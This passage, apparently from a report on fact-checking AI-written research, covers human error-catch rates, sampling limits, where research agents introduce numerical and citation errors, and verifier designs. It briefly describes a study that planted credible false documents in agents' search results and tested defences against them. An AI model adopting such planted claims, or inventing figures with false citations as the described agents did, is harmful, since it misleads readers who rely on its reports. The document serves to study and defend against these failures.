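Some of these practices depend on things that an AI-written report may not have. A magazine's checker can ask the writer for notes, and the writer can explain that the 12% came from the second row of a table. If a checker asks an agent where a number came from after the session has ended, the agent may give an equally fluent explanation, but it is a new guess unless the agent can read a record of its work. The record itself is better evidence than the explanation. It would include the agent's searches, the passages it extracted and, because web pages change, a saved copy of each page as the agent saw it.

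Indexing has a similar problem. The links in GAO's drafts come from people who know what evidence they used. Some agents, such as Nomad, add missing citations at the end, and those links may lead to a page that contains the number but wasn't its source. PwC's two different studies for the same 90% look like the result of searching for a citation afterward, though a hurried person could have done the same. An agent would do better to save the exact passage or table cell when it first extracts a figure and keep that link through every rewrite.

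When an agent calculates a number, the checker uses the code, its inputs and its outputs in place of the author's files. In a case like Wellington's, someone would still have to notice that the staff list included some people twice.

When the author is unavailable, referencing suffers less than the other steps, because a referencer works from the evidence and isn't supposed to have helped write the report. But if the agent hasn't indexed its text, somebody has to build the index first, preferably someone other than the referencer. After half an hour of searching for a source for the 12%, almost anyone would be tempted to accept the first page that seemed to fit.

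Checkers can also still phone sources. UBS could say whether KPMG had described it correctly, whether a person or an AI wrote the description. A checker can't phone about every figure in a report with hundreds of them, but can call about the few that matter most and about any claim about a named organisation.

A human signature is a poor substitute for these steps unless the signer has opened the evidence. Despite its rule that a person must sign off every analysis, Deloitte counted some of Wellington's staff twice.

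## How many wrong numbers do people miss, and how many must they check?

Even people who open the evidence miss many errors. In the best-studied tests, they found roughly 60% of the planted ones. Anyone who checks a sample of a report's figures and finds nothing wrong has to allow for errors they may have missed.

### Specialists checking reports in their own field

Huang and colleagues tested how well specialists check AI-written reports. They recruited PhD students who each had at least one peer-reviewed, first-author paper in their field. They wanted current students because, in a pilot, senior researchers had often paid less attention to fine details. Each student wrote six research questions, and three deep-research systems wrote reports on them. The student then chose one report from each system, picking those they felt most confident checking.

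The students judged about 40 claims per report. In all, 143 of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and students got full pay only if they did well enough on them. Without AI help, the students judged 87 of the 143 correctly (60.8%).

Of the 143 claims, 120 were seeded errors, so a student who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The published score doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms, but it shows that the students misjudged 56 claims. Only 23 claims were true, so between 33 and 56 of those misjudgments were missed errors. The students therefore caught between 53% and 73% of the seeded errors, assuming that any verdict except "supported" counted as a catch.

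Many of the seeded errors did not involve numbers. In one, the original report listed persistence among the factors associated with language learners' listening scores, and the altered version made it the primary factor. The 60.8% is therefore a score for checking research claims in general, and the students may have done better or worse on numbers.

### Auditing an AI's evidence

The students did much better when they could examine an AI verifier's evidence. In Huang and colleagues' procedure, Audit-then-Score, a person first gives a verdict on each claim. An AI verifier then checks the same claims and, where its verdict differs, submits that verdict with reasons and evidence. The person compares the two arguments and changes the original verdict only if the AI's argument is stronger. The researchers score the verifier after these corrections, so it doesn't lose marks for being right when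 the person was wrong.

After the unaided round, the students did three rounds of auditing, using a stronger verifier each time. The first was SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent, and the other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval. The students knew that both they and the AI had made mistakes, but they didn't know how good each verifier was.

| Round | AI verifier | Hidden claims judged correctly | Claims that needed work | Share of the students' time |
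|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

In the researchers' breakdown of the first audit, the students had at first been wrong about 56 hidden claims. The verifier was right about 40 of those, and the students accepted its answer on 32. The verifier was wrong about 23 claims that the students had judged correctly, and they accepted its answer on only four. These changes raised the number of claims the students judged correctly from 87 to 115. The verifier alone got 104 right.

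On the other 16 claims, both were wrong, and the students corrected none of them. The procedure is weak here because an error that both the person and the AI accept causes no disagreement, so no one checks it again.

Some of the improvement may also have come from seeing the same claims again. Huang and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no comparison group that rechecked its work without AI. But auditing more disagreements did seem to help. When the researchers replayed the records as if the students had audited only a quarter of the disagreements in each round, the final score was 76.2% instead of 90.9%, and with three quarters it was 89.5%.

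Checking the full benchmark's 944 claims took more than 400 hours, or about 25 minutes per claim over all the rounds. These totals include reports that the researchers' own team checked.

### Contradictions within and across files

Checkers can also miss contradictions they could find without any outside source. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors. Each reviewed one applicant's bank statements, payslips and tax forms. In every file, AI agents had replaced the real owner's name, address and account numbers with those of an invented applicant, but left the amounts, dates and balances unchanged. Nobody told the reviewers that the files were altered.

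The editing left some mismatches, which the researchers knowingly kept. For example, a statement might give one account number in its summary and another in its details. The reviewers reported a problem caused by the editing in 9 of 23 judgements (39%) where a file contradicted itself, and in 5 of 78 (6%) where the contradiction was only between files. No reviewer noticed that the account numbers on the payslips differed from those on the bank statements.

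The reviewers mentioned odd shading and transactions that looked cropped, but the genuine statements had these features too. Every useful observation came from comparing two entries.

The study is too small to give a rate for the profession. The same mismatch often recurred in several files, so the 78 judgements aren't independent. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 for about 45 files. Even if they spent the full three hours mentioned in the advertisement, they averaged only about four minutes per file. Scam.ai, the company behind the study, sells software for detecting forged documents, so it benefits if people seem bad at this.

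The mismatches were in account and taxpayer numbers, and people may pay more attention to amounts. But a gap like the one between 39% and 6% probably exists in long reports too. To notice that 1.2 million homes in the summary have become 1.5 million on page 40, as in error (c) of the home-battery passage, a reader has to remember the first figure or go back to it. A program can compare repeated quantities without relying on a reader's memory.

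### Planted errors in spreadsheets

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) summarises nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people inspected spreadsheets for errors. On average, they found 60% of them.

Some errors are much harder to find than others. In one of the experiments, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% of the developers caught even the simplest error, and three of the errors were each caught by fewer than 10%. In another experiment, spreadsheet experience made people faster but no better at finding errors. Omissions are especially hard to notice because there is no wrong number to see.

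Adding a second or third checker helps, though less than one might expect. *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) reports an experiment in which 60 students searched alone for eight planted errors and then met in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. If the three members' misses had been independent, the groups would have found about 95%, so people tend to miss the same errors. The groups found no new errors when they met, and one left out an error that a member had already found. Two or three people could therefore work separately and combine their lists without meeting.

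The 60% figure is only a rough guide, because inspecting a formula is different from comparing a report with its sources. But it falls within the 53% to 73% range for Huang and colleagues' students, and it is a reasonable figure to plan with when nobody has measured the checker's own rate.

### Trusting what looks checked

All these people had agreed to look for problems, but ordinary readers may not look at all. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time.

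Researchers who recorded what people did found much less checking. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. They used the mouse to check a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The survey and the experiment may both be right, since 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one. The participants also had little reason to care whether the answers were correct, and might check more carefully at work.

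People who use AI for research can be trusting too. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly used an AI tool for literature reviews rated their trust in its unchecked summaries and reports at 4 or 5 out of 5. The study found no clear difference between researchers and other users.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this habit as automation bias, in which people rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. An AI's explanation can make the habit worse. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only an AI's explanation.

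The group with AI explanations caught about 40% of the wrong answers. This estimate uses two figures the researchers report for each group: how often it was right (accuracy) and how often it accepted an answer (acceptance). With 30% of answers wrong, the share of wrong answers caught is roughly 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6, which for this group is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6.

| What people could see | Time per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
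|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 46 seconds | about 74% | about 91% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33 seconds | about 81% | about 84% |
| An AI explanation | 25 seconds | about 40% | about 98% |

People who saw the explanations were faster and just as confident, but missed most of the errors. However, the researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, while telling participants that a different AI would check the answers. A verifier free to disagree should mislead people less often.

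People judged misleading claims only slightly better than an AI checker did in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, a study by Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026). The 22 participants had an article about films, the data behind it, the AI checker and tools for making charts. On two misleading claims, they gave the right verdict 15 times out of 29, and the AI checker 12 times. Their average confidence across all their verdicts was 6.35 out of 7. Most of the mistakes concerned a single claim. Dramas did have the highest average rating, but the article concluded from this that audiences universally prefer serious stories, an error that checking only the number would have missed.

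*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the experiments and found that general warnings that AI makes mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Source citations and descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. The finding about citations seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues' results, but a citation can both raise trust and make checking easier, and it protects only the readers who open it.

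The students in Huang and colleagues' study may have resisted the AI's bad advice because they had already reached their own verdicts and could see its evidence. None of these studies tested whether deciding before seeing the AI's verdict makes a difference, but a checker loses little by writing down their own verdict first.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose someone checks 60 randomly chosen figures from a long report and finds no errors. If 5% of the report's figures were wrong and the checker never missed an error, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Finding no errors in 60 figures is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 5%.

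If a sample of n numbers contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small error rate p. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one sample in 20 would contain no errors.

A checker who misses errors will see more samples that look clean, so the limit must be higher. If the checker catches a share d of the errors, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). With 60 figures checked and a 60% catch rate, it is 3/36, or about 8.3%.

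| Figures checked, no errors found | Limit if the checker catches every error | Limit if the checker catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 16.7% |
| 60 | 5% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.7% |

The calculation assumes that every figure had the same chance of selection, so the checker can't take the first 60 figures or skip those whose sources are hard to open. Picking three tables and checking everything in them doesn't work either, because an agent may have misread a different table. The checker also has to decide beforehand what counts as an error, including whether a correct number with a bad citation does.

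The hardest assumption to justify is the catch rate, because it depends on the kind of error. In the spreadsheet experiment, the catch rate for the hardest errors was 10%. If every mistake in a report were that hard to spot, 60 checks that found no errors would give a limit of 50%. A checker who never compares denominators could pass every figure in a report full of wrong denominators.

If the sample contains errors, the limit rises. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 for one error and 6.3 for two. One error in 60 figures, with a 60% catch rate, gives a limit of 4.7/36, or 13%.

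### The figure that the decision depends on

A report with a low error rate can still mislead if an important figure is wrong. Suppose an investor's decision depends on a single growth rate in a report with 200 figures. A random sample of 60 has a 30% chance of including it. If the growth rate is wrong and the checker catches 60% of the errors in the sample, the chance of finding the mistake is 18%.

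Auditors of company accounts can use monetary-unit sampling to give large items more attention. They draw individual dollars at random or at regular intervals, then check the invoice each dollar belongs to. If they take every 10,000th dollar, an invoice for $10,000 or more is certain to come up, while one for $500 has a 5% chance. The method is good at finding overstated amounts but poor at finding understated ones, because an invoice recorded as far too small is unlikely to come up.

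The figures in a report have no obvious common unit, like the dollar, for comparing their importance. A 3% growth rate may matter more than a $50 billion market size, so someone has to judge how much each figure affects the conclusions.

Huang and colleagues made that judgement with a five-level scale, which runs from irrelevant claims at the bottom to claims at the top whose removal would break the report's main argument. In their example, 40% of the checks go to the top level, 35% to the next, 20% to the middle and 5% to minor context. For 40 claims, that means 16, 14, 8 and 2. Within each level, they were more likely to pick claims that an automatic verifier had doubted. Checkers therefore spend their time where errors are likely or harmful, but the error rate among the selected claims isn't the error rate of the whole report.

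In *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (2007) objects to checking only the riskiest parts of a spreadsheet. Ordinary formulas are less likely to be wrong, but there are so many more of them that they probably contain most of the errors. The same could be true of a report. If 10% of 40 risky figures and 3% of the other 160 were wrong, the risky ones would contain four errors and the others about five. Panko also found no evidence for the common belief that a quick look catches the most serious mistakes.

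### A plan for 200 figures

A reader can combine the two approaches by checking the most important figures first and then a random sample of the rest. Suppose a company is using a report with 200 figures to decide whether to invest in battery makers.

Someone first lists the 20 figures that could change the decision, including any that feed into later calculations. Two people then check each figure against its source. They work separately because in Huang and colleagues' pilot, a second checker from a slightly different field often deferred to the first. Each writes down a verdict before reading an AI verifier's evidence. If each person catches 60% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. The real rate is probably lower, since people tend to miss the same errors.

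One person then checks 60 figures drawn at random from the other 180. If all 60 seem right, the formula gives a limit of 8.3%, or 15 wrong figures among the 180. The formula slightly overstates the limit here because the sample covers a third of the figures. An exact calculation gives a limit of 13, or 7 if the checker never misses an error.

The plan takes 100 checks, 40 on the key figures and 60 on the sample. The table compares it with other ways of using the same effort, assuming each person catches 60% of errors.

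| Use of 100 checks | Chance of catching an error in one decisive figure | Limit on the error rate if the random sample is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random figures | 30% | 5% for the whole report |
| The 100 most important figures | 60% | None for the other 100 |
| 20 key figures twice, then 60 random ones | Up to 84% | 8.3% for the other 180 |

Even if only 3% of the 180 figures are wrong, the checker has about a 70% chance of finding at least one error in the sample. If one turns up, the company should look for the cause and check every other figure from the same table or source. If the sample contains two or more errors, it would be sensible to check the remaining 120 figures as well.

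The company can also test its checker by planting ten extra errors in the working copy and keeping a list so it can remove them afterwards. Ten errors are enough to expose a checker who is barely reading, but too few to measure the catch rate precisely. If the checker finds six, the true rate could be from about 26% to 88%.

Checking all 200 figures, as GAO would, ensures that no important figure is skipped, but it doesn't guarantee that every error is caught. If the report contains three errors, one person with a 60% catch rate would miss all three about 6% of the time.

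The time needed for checking depends mostly on how hard it is to find the evidence. Participants in Irons and colleagues' study, who had a short article in front of them, took 46 seconds per check. At that pace, 100 checks would take about an hour and a quarter. At 25 minutes each, as in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, they would take about 42 hours.

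## Where do the errors arise, and can the agent stop them itself?

Checking 100 figures by hand can take a working week, so an agent that caught its own mistakes would save time. Studies that trace errors back through an agent's work suggest that most arise after it has found the right page, when it combines sources, calculates a figure or attaches a citation. Some agents have checks at these steps, but the evidence that the checks work is uneven because only some researchers have run the same agent with and without them.

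### How installation costs become battery prices

Error (d) in the home-battery passage shows how a number can change as an agent processes it. In the invented survey, installation costs fell by 12% while the battery's price stayed at $7,500.

| Step | What the agent writes | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | "Average installation cost fell by 12%, from $2,500 to $2,200" | Nothing |
| Note-taking | "Installers report costs down 12%" | The kind of cost is missing |
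| Merging | "Home batteries: $7,500 the year before; costs down 12%" | The 12% seems to describe the battery |
| Calculation | "$7,500 × 0.88 = $6,600" | Correct arithmetic gives a false price |
| Drafting | "Battery prices fell by 12% to $6,600, according to a survey of installers" | The false price has a citation |

The trouble began with the note, although the note is true. Agents may take these steps in a different order or merge several times.

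### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Most citation audits compare the finished report with web pages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares what each agent in a system wrote with what that agent had received. It tests the three top-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench (MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q), using 20 of the benchmark's questions.

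For each sentence, GPT-5 mini first searches the agent's inputs for supporting passages. A sentence that they don't fully support counts as a hallucination. If they do support it, the model checks whether those passages had citations and whether the agent passed them on. A supported sentence can still fail because it relies on uncited input, has no citations, or is missing one that it needs.

| Work tested | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
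|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft by a separate reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's final text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Each percentage is the share of sentences or extracts with an error. Agents made errors much less often when working with one page than with several, but the models differed too. In AI-Q, a small model, Nemotron Nano 30B, wrote the research notes, while GPT-5.2 ran the orchestrator, which also writes the final text.

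Two of the research notes show how merging separates a figure from its source. According to one, the US arm of the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, or roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The cited press release contains the $1 billion but not the 0.5%, which came from a LinkedIn post and another article. According to the other note, large pension investors hold 6–7% of their assets in infrastructure and public reserve funds hold about 9%. The agent had read these figures in other documents but cited only an OECD report that doesn't support them. The orchestrator then copied the figures and the bad citation.

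### Why the last agent gets most of the blame

Hirsch and colleagues work backwards to find where an error in the final report began. They first test the orchestrator's sentence against its inputs. If it passes, they run the same test on the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and continue until a test fails or they reach a web page.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began at the orchestrator and 14.8% at the researcher agents. Most of the orchestrator's errors were missing or incomplete citations. In the paper's detailed results, 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The abstract gives this share as roughly 31%, but in the detailed results 31% is the share for all errors in the final reports.

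This method probably overstates the orchestrator's share of the errors, because the search stops at the first failure it finds. Suppose a researcher agent invents a figure and the orchestrator copies it but drops the citation. The test finds the missing citation, attributes the error to the orchestrator and stops before it reaches the researcher agent's invented figure. That may help explain why AI-Q's research notes failed so often but were so rarely identified as the source of an error, though the orchestrator also leaves many notes unused.

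The method can also miss a fault like the one in the battery example. "Installers report costs down 12%" would pass, because the survey supports it. The method finds the step where a sentence stops being supported, which may come after the step that lost the information.

A claim counted as a hallucination in this test can still be true. In one case, the orchestrator added details about a Japanese consumer study that weren't in its notes, but some of them were in the cited article.

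Human annotators agreed with the automatic verdict on 76% of 50 sentences, all from AI-Q. The researchers also left out tables, where many of a report's figures appear, so their percentages don't show where errors in numbers arise.

TrajectoryKit, by contrast, runs every agent on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and 95% of the errors in its final reports were hallucinations. The researchers read some of them and repeatedly found precise, invented statistics cited to sources that didn't contain them.

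### Errors that start early

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) audited whole research runs, including plans and intermediate summaries. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 tasks. They chose 75 because two open-source agents had made many errors on them, and made the other 25 by altering questions so that they had no answer. The error rates therefore apply to hard cases rather than ordinary use.

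Across six systems, including those of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, 10% to 15% of claims had no support in the sources the agent was recorded as reading. Another 7% to 21% had support, but on a different page from the one cited. The researchers call the first group fabrications, but "not found" would be safer, because for the commercial systems they could see only the activity displayed on the website, and an agent may have read more than that.

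Some errors led to others. In Gemini's and OpenAI's runs, more than 57% of the errors that set off later ones came in the first third of the run. This is weak evidence that early mistakes are especially harmful, because an early error also has more time in which to be followed by another. If errors were spread evenly and any two were equally likely to be linked, the earlier of the two would fall in the first third 56% of the time. A language model judged which claims followed from others, and nobody corrected an early error to see whether the later ones disappeared.

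The agents also used much less of the material from pages they found later in a run, even when those pages were more relevant. So an agent that first finds last year's count of 1.2 million homes with batteries might keep it after finding this year's count of 1.5 million.

These results don't contradict the finding about AI-Q's orchestrator. Zhan and colleagues accept an uncited claim if any page the agent read supports it, while Hirsch and colleagues count the missing citation as an error. Many citations disappear in the final draft, so Hirsch and colleagues find more errors there.

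### Right inputs, wrong sum

*DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tasks made up almost entirely of numbers. Each of the 100 tasks is a table with eight companies or similar subjects and eight questions about each. Most answers require several sources and a calculation. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 33% and the worst, Kimi K2.6, scored 17%.

Two annotators sorted 500 failed answers by cause.

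| Cause of failure | Four best models | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or incomplete calculation from the right inputs | 31% | 24% |
| Precise figure where the evidence gave a range or nothing | 22% | 38% |
| Unexplained choice of source | 18% | 14% |
| Change of scope | 15% | 12% |
| Failure to find an available source | 14% | 12% |

The first three causes account for 71% of the failures for the better models and 76% for the others. The researchers group them as problems of derivation (working out a figure) and calibration (dealing with conflicting or missing evidence), and conclude that retrieval isn't the bottleneck.

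That conclusion is a little too strong. One question in eight asks only for a figure stated directly in a primary document, and the models averaged 33% of the marks on those, compared with 26% on questions that need a calculation. Looking up a figure was still hard, even if the agent usually found the right document.

The weaker models tend to give more precise figures than their evidence justifies, which fits TrajectoryKit's invented statistics but also includes numbers found in poor sources. When a company hadn't disclosed a figure, Qwen 3.6 Plus gave a precise number from an anonymous blog. Claude Opus 4.7 answered that the figure wasn't available and got full marks.

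The paper's example of a faulty calculation is the gross profit per vehicle of the Chinese carmaker BYD. The reference answer multiplies car revenue of 602 billion yuan by the 20.2% margin on cars and divides by 4.27 million vehicles, which gives about 28,500 yuan. GPT-5.5 found all three numbers but applied the margin to the whole company's revenue of 777 billion yuan. That gives about 36,800 yuan, which is 29% too high. The paper, however, describes the model's answer as 34% below the reference, and a reader can't tell from the paper whether an input or the percentage is wrong.

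### Changing what the writer receives

Based on their findings, Hirsch and colleagues made two small changes to AI-Q and tested them separately on 50 questions. One replaced the error-prone research notes with extracts from the cited pages. The other added a sentence telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation.

| Version of AI-Q | Sentences supported by their citations | Citation precision | Report quality |
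|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 |

Citation precision here is the share of citations that belong with their sentence. The figures after ± are standard errors, which measure how much a result might vary with a different set of questions. A five-point gain is not much larger than the standard errors, so it could be chance. All three versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might give a clearer result, but the paper doesn't report one. The rise in precision from 87.6% to 94.1% is somewhat better evidence for using extracts.

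The added instruction seems to have improved the citations without reducing hallucinations by the orchestrator. Their share of all errors rose from about 25% to 31%, but the total number of errors fell, so about nine in every 100 sentences contained one both before and after the change.

### Short citation keys

Short keys like Nomad's keep models from garbling web addresses, but the system must still replace each key with a working link in the final report. MS-Agent's agents cite their notes with codes such as "Note: 02e74b", and some of these codes remained in the final reports, where they mean nothing to a reader. Hirsch and colleagues counted these leftover codes as missing citations.

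The number beside a correct link can also still be wrong. TrajectoryKit's software turns numbered citations into links on publication, but the cited sources supported only 7.1% of the sentences that needed support. The three systems differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show how much short keys help.

### A verifier before the writing starts

In Nomad, one agent investigates a question and submits a short finding. A second agent searches the same sources, checks the evidence and gives the finding a score. If the score is too low, the first agent gets the objections and tries again. Only findings that pass go on to the report writer.

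Jia and colleagues compared Nomad's numbers with those of two other agents, but the systems differ in much more than the verifier, so the comparison can't show what the verifier adds. The verifier checks the short finding, but the writer works from the full record of the investigation, so the report can include figures the verifier never checked.

A verifier that uses the same sources may also trust the same bad page. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues added false but credible-looking documents to research agents' search results, without publishing anything on the web. One such document led the agents to adopt its false conclusion in an average of 54.7% of reports, compared with none without it. The study measured false conclusions rather than wrong figures, but an agent could take a false figure from a page in the same way.

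The researchers had kept only documents that five language models, each with a search tool, had all identified as misleading. Models can therefore identify a misleading document when asked to check it, and still rely on it during a long task.

They also tested two defences on the open-source agent DeerFlow, using three models. One was an instruction to verify evidence throughout the research. The other was a second agent that searched again and checked the finished report claim by claim.

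| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Claim-by-claim check afterwards | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Each range covers the three models. Each defence helped with every model, but neither solved the problem. With Intern-S1-Pro, using both together left more false conclusions (62%) than using either one alone (57% and 58%). The second agent searched the same mixture of good and bad pages, so it may have found the misleading document again and taken it as confirmation.

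### Calculation by code

An agent that does its arithmetic in code should avoid slips such as calling a rise from $4.0 billion to $5.0 billion a 20% increase instead of 25%. Code wouldn't have prevented the BYD error, because the model chose the wrong revenue figure to multiply. To catch that mistake, the software would need to store what each input measures and reject any calculation that multiplies the margin on cars by the whole company's revenue.

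Xie and colleagues don't separate arithmetic errors from wrong inputs, so their 31% figure for faulty calculations doesn't show how many errors code could prevent. They also compare different models, not the same model with and without code. The saved code would at least let a checker see which revenue figure the model had used.

### A list of approved figures

SAGE, the system described in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, runs experiments and writes papers about them. Before it drafts a paper, its software lists the results that the writer may put in tables. The list includes an instruction to leave out a margin of error if the experiment didn't measure one. After drafting, a check puts three dashes in place of any table entry that doesn't match the stored results.

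The stored results include rounded values, percentages and some approved calculations. Without these, the gate would blank many correct figures. But 100 results form 4,950 pairs, so a gate that accepted the difference between any two results would let through many wrong numbers by coincidence.

The gate's software mishandled the commas in large numbers and blanked real results, so that 13,365,000 became "13,---,000". In a paper on quantum computing, it blanked 24 values this way before the researchers fixed the fault and restored them.

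The gate also doesn't check the prose. In a paper on *E. coli* metabolism, the text gave a growth rate of 0.4678 per hour and 49 active reactions, but the matching table cells were blank. One table even showed a blank in bold as the best result. The experiment had measured these values, so the writer could have filled the cells from the stored results. In another paper, the prose gave a standard deviation of 0.0002 that the gate had rightly removed from the table as unverified.

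These contradictions lowered the papers' scores. An AI judge gave the *E. coli* paper 5 out of 10. It gave 6 to a paper on the same topic from a simpler version of the system, even though that version had measured nothing. The judge's instructions are to reward papers for leaving out unverified numbers and to penalise papers whose text and tables disagree.

The researchers compared SAGE with a version that lacked its method for recovering from failed experiments. Both versions used the gate, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gate made the papers more accurate overall.
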